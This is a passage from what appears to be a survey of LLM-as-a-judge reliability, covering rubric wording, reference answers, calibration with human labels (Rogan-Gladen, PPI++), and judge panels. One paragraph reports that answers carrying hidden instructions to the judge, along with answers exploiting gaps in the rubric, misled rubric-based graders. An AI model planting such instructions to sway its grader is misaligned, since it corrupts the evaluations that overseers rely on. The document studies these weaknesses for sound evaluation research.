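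When a rubric item is vague, a judge can be swayed by the same impressions that sway an overall verdict. Most of the judges in Pan and colleagues' study did worse than their own average on items about general quality, staying on topic or keeping to a role. They also struggled with items about format, which a program could often check instead. Rewriting vague items needs care, because in one study that *SoK* reviews, agreement fell when language models elaborated on rubrics written by people.

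The wording and layout of a rubric can also affect scores. *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores* (2026) found that methods that relied directly on the rubric's text gave noticeably different scores when the criteria were reordered or paraphrased, while a method that first converted the rubric into a fixed scoring specification gave steadier scores. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) reports that small changes in wording can also alter verdicts on whether an answer is safe. In *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, just changing the order of the score options changed which answer ranked first on 15% to 41% of prompts. Scales with only two options were among the most affected, so yes-or-no items don't avoid the problem. For the judges that improved when scores were averaged over random orders, three orders gave about two thirds of the improvement that ten gave.

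A rubric can't reward or penalise what it doesn't mention. *Curse of Knowledge* tested answers designed to exploit gaps in the criteria, and on creative writing they misled one Qwen judge 27% of the time. Answers can also contain hidden instructions to the judge, which succeeded in 56.9% of attacks on rubric-based graders in a study cited by *SoK*. In a study of Thai bar exams, also in *SoK*, the grading rules didn't cover one point and the three examiners disagreed about it. Of 26 AI judges, 22 gave scores that fit or nearly fit the majority's reading and none adopted the minority's, so a vote among them would have hidden a reasonable disagreement.

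*Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* recommends measuring how often a judge wrongly passes or fails each line of a checklist, using labels known to be correct. These rates show which lines need rewriting, but not which lines are missing from the checklist.

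## Does a reference answer make the judge fairer?

A reference answer gives the judge something to check against, so the verdict depends less on what the judge knows and how an answer looks. In Lin's exam study, official answers improved reliability much more than marking criteria did. Other studies have found large gains in accuracy, at least for weaker judges and for questions with one right answer. There is much less evidence on whether a reference reduces the effect of length, formatting or tone.

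### What a reference adds

In reference-guided grading, the judge's prompt includes a reference answer along with the question and the answers being graded. An expert or a stronger model can write the reference, or the judge can first answer the question itself. *RevisEval* (2025) adapts the reference to each answer, because a fixed reference adds noise when many different answers are acceptable. To check a summary, the judge can also read the source document, which contains the facts but not an example summary.

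*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) made the method known and found that judges struggled with mathematics, reasoning and code. Model-written reference answers improved the judges' agreement with people. Galileo's *How to Use MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* reports that the failure rate on complex tasks fell from 70% to 15%.

A reference answer should make it harder for surface cues to decide the verdict, because a confident tone can't make a wrong number match the reference. But a reference can outweigh a cue without weakening it. Suppose a judge prefers a right answer to a wrong one by 0.5 in log-odds, and bold text adds 1.0 to whichever answer has it. If the wrong answer has the bold text, the right one has log-odds of −0.5 and wins 38% of the time. If a reference raises the judge's preference for the right answer to 2.0, its log-odds rise to 1.0 and it wins 73%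 of the time, though bold text still adds 1.0 to the wrong answer.

The reference nearly doubles accuracy on these pairs, but bold text still adds 1.0 to an answer's score. When two answers are equally good, the judge picks the bold one 73% of the time with or without the reference, so the bias score b is 0.46 in both cases. To test whether a reference also shrinks the effect of the cue, researchers would have to run the judge with and without a reference on pairs with equal content, such as Soumik's padded and formatted copies.

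*Reference-Guided Verdict* (2024) reports no significant self-preference bias among judges that had reference answers, and it attributes this to the references. But self-preference varies so much between judges and tasks that confirming the cause would require comparing the same judges with and without references.

### Telling the judge how to use the reference

*References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains* (Shi, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 open-weight judges on pairs of answers from five datasets in which people had marked the better answer. GPT-4o, which the researchers considered more capable than any of the judges, wrote most of the reference answers. Each judge compared every pair in both orders.

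The researchers wrote two prompts. In RefEval, they ask the judge which answer follows the instruction better, and tell it to check facts against the reference and discourage content that goes beyond it. In RefMatch, they ask which answer is more similar to the reference, in style as well as meaning. The table shows how often the judges agreed with people. LLMBar is a test set for judges. In its adversarial part, the worse answer has superficially appealing features, such as an engaging tone or better formatting.

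| Prompt | Author of the reference | All five datasets | LLMBar-Natural | LLMBar-Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLMBar's basic prompt | None | 72.3% | 83.1% | 61.7% |
| Shi and colleagues' own | None | 73.7% | 83.4% | 67.8% |
| LLMBar's reference prompt | The judge | 73.3% | 84.6% | 66.7% |
| LLMBar's reference prompt | GPT-4o | 74.0% | 85.5% | 66.3% |
| RefMatch | GPT-4o | 77.7% | 84.6% | 74.1% |
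| RefEval | GPT-4o | 79.1% | 86.8% | 74.9% |

References written by GPT-4o hardly helped with LLMBar's prompt, which gives little guidance on using them. RefEval scored 5.4 points higher than the researchers' own prompt without a reference. Weak judges tended to gain the most. Llama-3-8B rose from 72.3% to 77.5%, while Llama-3.1-70B rose only from 85.6% to 85.9%. GPT-4o gained less than a point from its own references.

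The study's adversarial pairs come closest to testing whether a reference helps judges resist cues such as attractive formatting, but the results don't show that it does. RefEval gained 7.1 points on the adversarial pairs and 3.4 on the natural pairs. But the judges had started with about twice as many errors on the adversarial pairs, so RefEval removed a similar share of the errors in both sets (22% and 20%). The answers in each pair also differ in substance, so the gain could have come entirely from better evidence, as in the bold-text example.

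Better references seemed to help strong judges too, but the evidence is weak. GPT-4o's accuracy on the adversarial pairs rose from 86.8% to 88.4% after an expert edited 23 of the references. The researchers had picked those 23 from cases GPT-4o had judged wrongly, so the edits could hardly have lowered its score.

### When the reference's style becomes a cue

RefMatch makes style part of the task, because a bulleted answer resembles a bulleted reference more than a paragraph with the same content does. RefEval can have a similar effect on length, because useful detail counts against an answer if the reference lacks it. A judge might then favour answers that match the length of GPT-4o's instead of favouring long ones. RefEval raised the average agreement between judges from 76.6% to 81.4%. Shared evidence could explain the increase, but so could a shared preference for the reference's style.

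Style matters more when a model trains on the judge's verdicts. Shi and colleagues first trained two small models to imitate about 60,000 answers by DeepSeek-V3. Each model then wrote five new answers to each question and judged all ten pairs, using DeepSeek's answer as the reference. The researchers then used DPO, an algorithm that learns directly from preference pairs, to train each model to favour its best answer over its worst. The table compares this with other ways of choosing the best and worst answers.

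| Scoring method | Llama, AlpacaEval | Llama, Arena-Hard | Qwen, AlpacaEval | Qwen, Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (imitation only) | 53.9 | 42.2 | 48.8 | 56.5 |
| Word overlap with the reference | 56.4 | 52.1 | 50.9 | 67.4 |
| Judge without a reference | 67.5 | 53.8 | 65.1 | 71.8 |
| Judge with RefEval | 73.1 | 58.7 | 70.0 | 74.1 |
| ArmoRM reward model | 73.9 | 58.6 | 66.8 | 72.2 |

RefEval beat the judge without a reference by 2.3 to 5.6 points, although the smallest gain is within the margin of error. It did about as well as ArmoRM, a reward model that needed separate preference data for training.

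OpenAI models judged both benchmarks, so some of the gain may come from style. Word overlap counts only shared words and word pairs, yet training on it raised the Arena-Hard scores by 10 to 11 points. Answers that share more words with the reference probably share more of its content, but the judges may also give higher scores to text that sounds like DeepSeek-V3. AlpacaEval's length control would remove only part of such an effect.

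Another experiment used references from GPT-4o-mini, a weaker model. RefEval's advantage for Llama was 16.6 points on Arena-Hard but only 1.8 on AlpacaEval. The Arena-Hard judge, GPT-4o, may have favoured a style close to its own, but this can't be the whole explanation because AlpacaEval's judge also came from OpenAI.

### One right answer or many

A correct reference can also make a judge worse. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026) had Gemini 2.5 Flash check 310 news summaries for factual errors, varying only the material provided with each summary. As in the rubric tests, a balanced accuracy of 0.5 is chance.

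| Shown with the summary | Faulty sentences flagged | Correct sentences flagged | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 93% | 80% | 0.565 |
| A human-written reference summary | 95% | 85% | 0.552 |
| The article | 84% | 31% | 0.769 |
| The article and the reference | 93% | 70% | 0.618 |

Giving the judge the reference alone did not help, and adding it to the article removed most of the article's benefit. In a separate test on short factual questions, however, the reference helped most. Balanced accuracy was 0.919 with the reference answer, 0.852 with the source text, and 0.645 with only the question and the answer being judged.

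The difference is in how many answers are acceptable. Two good summaries of a trial may both report the verdict, while only one gives the date. If the reference leaves out the date, it can't support a sentence that includes it, so the judge flags a true statement as an error. A question with one right answer doesn't have this problem, because an answer that contradicts the reference is wrong. Part of the advantage on short questions is simply that a correct answer more or less repeats the reference. But the judge also caught slightly more wrong answers with the reference (88.2%) than with the source text (85.0%).

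Kumar and colleagues suggest that even when the judge had the article, it relied on the reference because comparing two short summaries is easier than searching a long text. They didn't test this explanation. Repeated runs gave nearly the same results, but the experiment used only one judge and one dataset for each task, and the test on short questions was exploratory.

By contrast, Shi and colleagues' RefEval prompt improved accuracy on summaries from 71.0% to 74.5%. Their judges compared two summaries, and both would usually contain something that the reference left out. Unfair penalties for such details partly cancel in a comparison, but not when a judge checks one summary sentence by sentence.

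Checking answers against source documents avoids the problem of multiple good answers, and the judge doesn't need to see all of the text. In another of Kumar and colleagues' tests, the judge saw only the three source sentences closest to each claim, which made up 11% of the source, and found 98% as many errors as with the full text. Instructing the judge to cite a numbered source sentence for each complaint also reduced false alarms, from 3.36 to 2.88 per error-free answer.

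### When the judge disagrees with the reference

A reference helps only if the judge uses it. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, tested this by replacing true references with false ones. For each question, drawn from one of four datasets, they wrote one answer that matched the true reference and one that matched the false one. The judge had to mark each answer by the reference in the prompt. For example, when the reference for Mowgli's main enemy in *The Jungle Book* was changed from Shere Khan to Bing Russell, an actor, the judge should have marked an answer naming Russell as correct.

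On SciQ, a set of science questions, GPT-4o graded 98.5% of answers correctly when the reference answers were true and 49.8% when they were random false ones. With false references, it accepted only 14.0% of the answers that matched the reference, but it also rejected 85.5% of the true answers. It often behaved as if an answer had to agree with both the reference and its own knowledge. Qwen-2.5-72B followed its own knowledge more closely and accepted 77% of the true answers despite the false references.

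False references did less damage when they sounded plausible. The drop nearly disappeared when the false reference was the judge's own wrong answer to the question, so the judges could follow a false reference. The true reference worked about as well on those questions, even though it contradicted what the judge believed. The judges probably held those wrong beliefs less firmly than they held basic scientific facts.

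Lee and colleagues tried four changes to GPT-4o's prompt. The table shows how many points of accuracy GPT-4o lost when false references replaced true ones. PopQA consists largely of questions about people.

| Prompt | SciQ, random | SciQ, plausible | PopQA, random | PopQA, plausible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 48.7 | 22.0 | 27.1 | 10.9 |
| Use only the reference | 34.1 | 20.2 | 18.5 | 10.4 |
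| Worked examples | 49.2 | 26.6 | 25.9 | 12.4 |
| Reasoning steps | 66.2 | 17.8 | 15.7 | 2.3 |
| Reasoning steps, majority vote | 65.4 | 11.8 | 16.7 | 2.0 |

Explicitly telling the judge to use only the reference helped somewhat, but most of the loss remained. Adding reasoning steps improved results with plausible references but made them much worse with random references on SciQ. The researchers read 50 cases in which reasoning had turned a correct verdict into a wrong one, and in all of them GPT-4o had openly used its own knowledge to overrule the reference.

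Some reasoning models did much better. GPT-5 never lost more than 2.8 points. The reasoning version of Qwen-3-30B lost 13.8 points on SciQ with random references, compared with 49.3 for the ordinary version. But on the same test, the smaller Qwen-3-4B lost almost as much with reasoning (40.0 points) as without it (44.3). Among models without reasoning, larger ones didn't reliably do better.

A judge that follows the reference closely will reject correct answers when the reference is wrong. With random false references on SciQ, GPT-5 rejected 91.8% of the true answers, as the test required. A mistake in a real answer key would likewise penalize every model that got the question right. GPT-4o followed the false references less closely, but it still rejected most of the true answers, so it gave little protection against a bad key.

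### References the judge writes itself

A judge can answer the question first and use its own answer as the reference. This requires no expert or stronger model, but the quality of the reference depends on what the judge knows. *Do Before You Judge* (Lin, Wei and colleagues, 2025) tested eleven models that marked single answers as correct or incorrect, either by reasoning step by step or by using their own earlier answer as a reference. On MMLU Pro, a difficult multiple-choice exam, the self-written reference gave better results only for models that answered more than about half of the questions correctly. The researchers expect this threshold to vary between datasets.

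The self-written reference also made the judge's mistakes match the gaps in its knowledge more closely. For Llama 3.1 405B, the correlation between answering an MMLU Pro question correctly and correctly judging another model's answer to it rose from 0.28 to 0.57, adjusted for whether that answer was right. A judge's exam score therefore predicts more reliably how well it will judge, which makes choosing a judge easier. But the judge will also more often reject a correct answer to a question it got wrong.

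*No Free Labels* (2025) found that judges agreed less with people on questions the judges couldn't answer themselves, and that giving them a correct human-written reference restored much of the lost agreement. A reference the judge writes itself can't supply knowledge it lacks. On the difficult pairs in *JudgeBench* (2024), GPT-4o scored only 57% with Arena-Hard's prompt, which has the judge write its own answer first.

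A judge may form its own reference answer without being told to. In Kumar and colleagues' test on short questions, the judge flagged 20% of correct answers when it saw only the answer, but 54% when it also saw the question. They suggest that seeing the question led the judge to think of its own answer and reject anything different. The two prompts also differed in wording, which may explain some of the gap.

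A reference written by the judge itself could make self-preference much worse. Suppose a judge answers 80% of questions correctly, gives the same answer every time, and passes only answers that match it. The judge then passes all of its own wrong answers, but passes another model's wrong answer only if the judge made the same mistake. If that happens in 30% of the cases where the judge is wrong, it passes 0.2 × 0.3 = 6% of other models' wrong answers. A reference from an unrelated model would avoid this, as long as that model isn't also a candidate.

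## Can a small set of human labels correct a biased judge?

Calibration corrects a figure calculated from a judge's verdicts, such as the share of a model's answers that pass, whereas rubrics, reference answers and order swapping try to improve the verdicts themselves. People label a sample of the answers (the calibration set), and comparing their labels with the judge's verdicts shows how far off the judge is on average. This works when the labelled answers come from the model being scored. Reusing the correction for another model can make the figure less accurate than leaving it uncorrected, because the judge's error rates vary with cues such as answer length, which can differ between models.

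### Correcting a pass rate

Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions and gets 500 right. The judge passes 90% of the right answers (its sensitivity) and fails 70% of the wrong ones (its specificity). It therefore passes 450 right answers and 150 wrong ones, for a raw pass rate of 0.60. With a true rate θ, sensitivity q₁ and specificity q₀, the expected raw rate p is

$$p = \theta q_1 + (1-\theta)(1-q_0)$$

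Solving for θ gives the Rogan-Gladen correction:

$$\hat\theta = \frac{p + q_0 - 1}{q_0 + q_1 - 1} = \frac{0.60 + 0.70 - 1}{0.70 + 0.90 - 1} = \frac{0.30}{0.60} = 0.50$$

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published the formula in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) recommends it for AI judges. The formula recovers the true rate but doesn't identify which 150 of the 600 passes are wrong, so, like style control on a leaderboard, it doesn't help when individual verdicts matter.

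The judge in this example overrates models whose true accuracy is below 0.75 and underrates those above it. A model with no right answers would score 0.30, and a perfect one 0.90. A real difference of 10 points between two models shrinks to 6 in the raw scores. The formula's denominator, which statisticians call Youden's J, is the fraction of the difference that remains.

Dividing by J restores the difference but also magnifies any error in the raw rate. When J is 0.6, an error of 1 point becomes 1.7 points. When sensitivity and specificity are both 0.6, J is only 0.2 and the same error becomes 5 points. The formula can't be used for a judge that guesses at random, because J is 0 and the formula would divide by zero.

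In practice, sensitivity and specificity are estimates too. The variance of the corrected rate is approximately

$$\text{Var}(\hat\theta) = \frac{1}{J^2}\left[\frac{p(1-p)}{n} + (1-\theta)^2\,\frac{q_0(1-q_0)}{m_0} + \theta^2\,\frac{q_1(1-q_1)}{m_1}\right]$$

where n is the number of answers the judge has graded, and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of wrong and right answers in the calibration set. Verdicts are cheap, so an evaluator can make the first term very small. The other two depend on human labels. With 100 labels of each kind, the 95% interval in the example is about ±9 points. Ignoring the judge and simply calculating the pass rate from 200 human labels would give about ±7.

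So the judge's thousands of verdicts made the estimate worse. Lee and colleagues found that if sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must be above about 85% before the corrected judge can beat the human labels alone. None of the seven judges they tested on Arena's votes met this condition, though stronger ones such as Claude Opus 4.6 came closer. GPT-4.1-mini met it on the easier AlpacaEval data.

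The correction removed the bias on Arena. With GPT-4.1-mini as the judge and 10% of the votes as the calibration set, the average error in six models' win rates fell close to zero. But the 95% intervals were 18 to 27 points wide.

### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference, or PPI, needs neither sensitivity nor specificity. It takes the judge's average over all the answers and subtracts the judge's average error on the labelled ones:

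$$\hat\theta_{PPI} = \hat p - (\hat p_{\text{labelled}} - \bar Y)$$

The term in brackets is the judge's pass rate on the labelled answers minus Ȳ, the human pass rate on the same answers. If people pass 100 of 200 labelled answers and the judge passes 120, the average error is 0.10, so a raw rate of 0.60 becomes 0.50. The same subtraction works for scores from 1 to 10.

A refinement called PPI++ controls how much the judge counts:

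$$\hat\theta = \bar Y + \lambda\,(\hat p_{\text{unlabelled}} - \hat p_{\text{labelled}})$$

The estimate starts from the human pass rate on the labelled sample, Ȳ. The bracket compares the judge's pass rates on the unlabelled and labelled answers. If the judge passes a larger share of the unlabelled answers, the labelled sample probably contains a higher proportion of bad answers, so the estimate goes up.

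Setting λ to 0 ignores the judge, and setting it to 1 gives ordinary PPI. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that Rogan-Gladen belongs to the same family, with λ = 1/J. In the example, 1/J is 1.67, but the λ that minimises the variance is about 0.63. PPI++ estimates this variance-minimising λ from the data. With a poor judge, it is close to 0, so PPI++ relies almost entirely on the human labels.

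In *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove that PPI has lower variance than Rogan-Gladen unless the judge is perfect. For pass-or-fail labels, PPI++ with the best λ has the lowest variance that any such method can reach in large samples. The table shows 95% margins of error in percentage points, calculated from the variance formulas for a true rate of 50%, 200 human labels and unlimited judge verdicts.

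| Sensitivity / specificity | Rogan-Gladen | PPI | PPI++ | Human labels alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 / 0.95 | ±3.4 | ±3.1 | ±3.0 | ±6.9 |
| 0.90 / 0.70 | ±8.9 | ±6.0 | ±5.5 | ±6.9 |
| 0.60 / 0.60 | ±33.9 | ±8.8 | ±6.8 | ±6.9 |

Rogan-Gladen does worst because it uses the labels only to estimate the judge's error rates. Half of the labelled answers were right, which is already a decent estimate of the pass rate, but the method doesn't use it.

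With unlimited judge verdicts, PPI++ multiplies the effective number of human labels by 1/(1 − ρ²), where ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the human labels. In the middle row ρ² is 0.375, so 200 labels give an estimate as precise as 320 would alone. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) recommends a ρ² of at least 0.4, which it equates with a gain of about 1.5 times.

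Judges often fall short of that on human preferences. Chen and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 judge Arena battles between Claude Opus 4 and three rivals, with 10% of the human votes as labels. J was between 0.14 and 0.46. The 90% intervals were 76 to 96 points wide with Rogan-Gladen, 35 to 44 with PPI and 27 to 30 with PPI++. The 41 to 49 human votes in each calibration set would alone give an interval about 24 to 26 points wide, so the judges seem to have added nothing to the votes, even with PPI++, which was clearly the best correction.

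### Borrowing a correction from another model

PPI assumes that the labelled answers are a random sample of the answers being scored. Suppose the labelled answers instead come from an older model that gets 30% right. The judge in the main example would pass 48% of them, so its average error would be 0.18. Subtracting that error from a new model's raw pass rate of 0.60 gives 0.42, but the true rate is 0.50.

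Rogan-Gladen still returns 0.50, because sensitivity and specificity don't depend on how many answers are right. Lee and colleagues confirmed this in simulations where the share of correct answers in the labelled set varied from 25% to 75%. The main argument for Rogan-Gladen, despite its high variance, is that an evaluator could label one calibration set, measure the judge's error rates once and then correct every new model's score without further labels.

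The shortcut requires the judge to make the same errors on every model's answers, and a cue can easily break that assumption. Suppose a wordier model also gets half of its answers right, but its long explanations make wrong answers more convincing and lower the judge's specificity to 0.60. Its raw rate is 0.5 × 0.90 + 0.5 × 0.40 = 0.65. The old correction then gives

$$\frac{0.65 + 0.70 - 1}{0.60} = 0.58$$

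Before the correction, the wordier model was 5 points ahead of an equally good rival. After it, the lead is 8 points. In general, if the calibration set gives the error rates q₀ and q₁ and the judge's real rates on the new model differ from them by Δq₀ and Δq₁, the error is

$$\text{bias} = \frac{\theta\,\Delta q_1 - (1-\theta)\,\Delta q_0}{J}$$

Here Δq₀ is −0.10 and Δq₁ is 0, so the bias is 0.05/0.60, or about 8 points. If wordiness also made the judge accept more right answers, the bias would be larger.

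When two models share one calibration set, the other terms in the formula cancel, and the corrected gap between the models is the raw gap divided by J. As long as J is positive, this can't change which model is ahead. Shared calibration therefore can't correct a ranking that a cue has distorted, and it makes the distortion look bigger.

Fiedler tested this on MMLU-Pro with two models of similar ability, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B. The judge read each model's reasoning without the final answer and decided whether that reasoning led to the correct option. The exam's answer key replaced human labels. Shared calibration used labels for Qwen's answers only, as if Qwen were an existing model and Gemma a new one. The table shows Gemma's lead over Qwen in points, with Mistral Large as the judge.

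| Subject | True lead | Raw | Rogan-Gladen, shared | Rogan-Gladen, separate | PPI++, separate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | +0.3 | −4.6 | −8.9 | −3.7 | −0.9 |
| Biology | +4.8 | −12.7 | −33.0 | −0.2 | +14.9 |
| Law | +2.6 | +2.5 | +12.6 | −13.0 | +1.1 |
| Engineering | +1.2 | +9.3 | +20.8 | −7.3 | +4.4 |

The shared correction was further from the truth than the raw scores in all four subjects, and the same was true with a second judge, Gemma 4 31B. In biology, Mistral Large passed 99% of Qwen's right answers but only 75% of Gemma's. Correcting Gemma's score with Qwen's error rates gave an estimated accuracy of 24%, when the true figure was 77%. The experiment doesn't show what in Gemma's explanations made the judge reject them.

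PPI++ with separate labels for each model came closest overall, and it needed no more labels in total than the shared correction. In biology, it correctly identified which model was ahead but overestimated the lead, and the true value fell just outside its 95% interval (5.9 to 23.7 points). The uncorrected result for law was accurate only by luck, because the judge overrated both models by similar amounts and the errors cancelled.

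Fiedler recommends measuring J separately for each model before sharing a calibration set. In biology, J was 0.38 for Qwen and 0.09 for Gemma, a clear sign that the two shouldn't share one. In mathematics, the difference in J was small enough to be chance, yet the shared correction still put Qwen ahead by a margin that looked statistically significant. The check can therefore reveal a bad shared calibration but can't prove that one is safe. It also requires human labels for both models, so sharing saves much less labeling.

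As future work, Lee and colleagues propose estimating separate error rates for short and long answers, correcting each group's score and combining the results. This would fix the wordy model's score if length is what lowered the judge's specificity. But the evaluator has to know which cue matters, and each group needs its own human labels. Developers can also recalibrate a reward model's scores by length, which a later section covers.

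### When correcting the average isn't enough

A correction can make an average accurate even if the judge adds no information. *Right Order, Wrong Scale* (Lyu and Thompson, 2026) compared AI judges with workers experienced in the relevant occupation. The workers rated AI answers to workplace tasks from 1 to 9, where 7 or higher meant usable without edits. On the 4,501 test ratings, workers accepted 61.1% of the answers. The 33 judge configurations accepted from 3.0% (Claude Opus 4.7) to 97.9% (Llama 3.3 70B).

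Most of the judges ranked answers better than chance, but how well a judge ranked answers did little to predict whether its scores were too high or too low overall. A judge that scores five answers 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 ranks them the same way as a worker who scores them 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9. If a score of 7 or higher means the answer is accepted, the worker accepts three of them and the judge accepts none.

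Lyu and Thompson then recalibrated the judges' scores against workers' ratings and tested the result on other tasks. Converting each score into a predicted average rating almost eliminated the error in the mean. But the acceptance rate, estimated by counting predictions of 7 or higher, still had a median error of 10.7 points, because predicted averages bunch in the middle and too few reach 7. Converting each score directly into a probability of acceptance reduced that error to at most 0.1 points.

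However, predicting the workers' average acceptance rate on the other tasks for every answer produced an about equally accurate total. The human labels had supplied that average, so the judge's scores were hardly needed. This constant prediction would be useless for comparing models, though, because every model would get the same acceptance rate.

The recalibrated scores explained at most 8.5% of the variation in individual workers' ratings. Under the PPI++ formula, a correlation that weak can reduce the standard deviation of an estimate by at most 4.3%. At best, then, 915 human labels combined with judge scores would be as precise as 1,000 human labels alone. In practice, the median result of combining them was exactly as precise as using the human labels alone. Each answer had only one rating, so part of the unexplained variation is probably disagreement between workers. The judges may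 therefore be more accurate than they appear, but the disagreement still limits the savings because the estimate has to average it out.

Better judges would save more labels, but a judge no more accurate than the model it evaluates can't cut the number of labels needed by more than half, according to a 2025 proof by Dorner, Nastl and Hardt that Lyu and Thompson cite. This limit matters most for the newest models, because few judges are clearly better than they are.

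All these methods treat the human labels as correct. If people also mark wrong answers as correct when they are long and confident, the corrected rate will include their bias. The choice of labellers matters most for questions of value. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026), which offers a method for planning how many labels to collect, keeps expert ratings as the standard in areas such as safety and mental health.

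### Calibration by consensus

Some methods try to correct judges without human labels by moving each judge towards a group's consensus. In *UDA*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had ten language models answer 500 questions from Arena-Hard and judge one another's answers. Each judge's verdicts were used to rate every model. A small neural network then learned to adjust how much each verdict moved the ratings, so that every judge's ratings came closer to the average of all ten. The network also received a measure of how similar each answer was to the judge's own, which helped it discount self-preference.

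On 100 new questions, the network reduced the spread between the judges' ratings by 63% and raised the individual judges' average correlation with human ratings from 0.65 to 0.81. But averaging the ten judges' original ratings gave a correlation of 0.89, so an evaluator who already has all ten would do better to use that average.

Agreement between judges can also rise while accuracy falls. When Zhang and colleagues removed the information about the judge's own answer, the spread fell by 66%, slightly more than with that information included, but the correlation with human ratings dropped to 0.51, below its starting value. They acknowledge that if most judges share a bias, such as a preference for long answers, their method may reinforce it.

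Zhao, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, try to separate quality from shared biases by modelling both. In a simple version, judge j gives an answer the score

$$s_j = a_j Q + b_j C + \text{noise}$$

where Q is the answer's quality, C is a cue such as length, and a and b are the judge's sensitivities to each. If some judges respond strongly to length and others hardly at all, the pattern of agreement between them reveals that two things are influencing the scores. Across 12 benchmarks, CARE reduced errors by up to 26.8% compared with other ways of combining judges.

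The method fails if the ratio of length's effect to quality's effect is the same for every judge. If b is k times a for every judge, the score becomes a(Q + kC) plus noise, and quality and length merge into a single factor that can't be separated using the scores alone. Even when there are two distinct factors, the scores aren't enough to identify which one is quality. CARE normally assumes it is the stronger one. Where that may be wrong, Zhao and colleagues suggest using a small set of human ratings to decide.

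As in the rubric studies, judges often make the same mistakes. If the average correlation between n judges' errors is ρ̄, their combined verdicts carry about as much information as

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\bar\rho}$$

independent judges. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured an average correlation of 0.21 among ten judges made from five open-weight models with two prompts each. That makes them worth about 3.5 independent judges, and by this formula even an unlimited number of similar ones would be worth fewer than five.

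Errors were much more correlated among three stronger judges, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5. Each was right on 91% to 93% of pairs from RewardBench 2, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, and they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. The three are worth about 1.4 independent judges. Strong and weak judges' errors had little in common, so adding weaker judges to a panel of six strong ones raised its effective size from 1.9 to 3.8 independent judges. But the mixed panel's majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the majority vote of the three strongest judges.

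Hossain and colleagues could calculate these correlations only because the answer pairs came with reference labels. They recommend using a small trusted set to find errors that judges share. In the earlier example, a panel of judges with the same weakness would unanimously mark up to 40% of the wordier model's wrong answers as correct. A hundred labelled wrong answers would be enough to reveal this, whereas adding more judges with the same weakness would only make the panel look more certain.

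The gap between AI judges' agreement with one another and their accuracy depends on the kind of question. In *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge*, Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues (2026) compared five AI judges with three human raters on answers in eight Indian languages. On whether the language was acceptable, the judges' scores correlated with one another as well as the human raters' did (both 0.36), but the judges' scores correlated with the humans' at only 0.21. On whether an answer met the task's checkable requirements, the correlation between judges and humans was 0.42, close to the 0.47 among humans.

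Averaging more judges helped in both cases. For the checkable requirements, the average of two judges predicted the other raters' scores better than one person did. For language, Mukherjee and colleagues extrapolate that even an unlimited panel of such judges would do slightly worse than one person.

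## Do warnings, reasoning steps and self-critique make a judge fairer?

Unlike calibration, changing a judge's prompt needs no human labels and affects every verdict. The prompt can include an instruction to reason step by step, a warning about a particular cue, or an instruction to check the first verdict for bias. These changes often make verdicts more accurate, but some leave the bias in place or strengthen a different one.

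### Nine strategies on five judges

Soumik compared nine strategies, including a plain prompt, step-by-step reasoning, a rubric, order swapping and majority votes. With the combined prompt, the judge gives reasoning and rubric scores together, once with the answers in each order, and disagreeing verdicts count as a tie. Five judges compared 400 pairs of answers from MT-Bench, 200 from LLMBar and several sets of pairs with equal content, such as the padded and formatted copies described earlier.

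With the plain prompt, the judges' bias toward the first position was at most 0.04 on the scale from −1 to 1, while their bias toward markdown ranged from 0.10 to 0.76. The position figure probably understates the problem because it comes from pairs of identical answers, which are easy to call a tie. On MT-Bench's real pairs, requiring the same verdict in both orders raised GPT-4o's share of ties from 4% to 21%.

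Reasoning steps reduced style bias more consistently than the other strategies, but only by 21% for Gemini 2.5 Pro (from 0.76 to 0.60) and 28% for Claude Sonnet 4 (from 0.68 to 0.49). Most judges also became more likely to pick a padded answer. In the table, a positive length score means a preference for the longer answer.

| Judge | Style, plain prompt | Length, plain prompt | Length, reasoning | Length, combined |
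|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.76 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.32 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.72 | 0.24 | 0.32 | 0.36 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.68 | −0.12 | 0.06 | 0.14 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.40 | 0.44 | 0.46 | 0.56 |
| GPT-4o | 0.10 | −0.04 | 0.26 | 0.28 |

On average, the length score rose from 0.18 to 0.30 with reasoning and to 0.33 with the combined prompt. With only 50 pairs per judge, many of the individual changes could be due to chance, but reasoning didn't lower the score for any judge. The rubric may add to the problem because it includes completeness and depth of reasoning, and a padded answer can look better on both.

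Despite its low style score, GPT-4o favoured markdown on factual questions (0.40) and plain prose in creative writing (−0.45), although each figure rests on only 20 comparisons. An instruction that pushed it away from markdown everywhere would improve its verdicts on factual questions but worsen them in creative writing.

The next table shows how often the judges agreed with the human labels.

| Judge | MT-Bench, plain | MT-Bench, reasoning | MT-Bench, combined | LLMBar, plain | LLMBar, reasoning | LLMBar, swapping | LLMBar, combined |
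|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0% | 66.2% | 65.5% | 83.5% | 83.5% | 76.0% | 76.5% |
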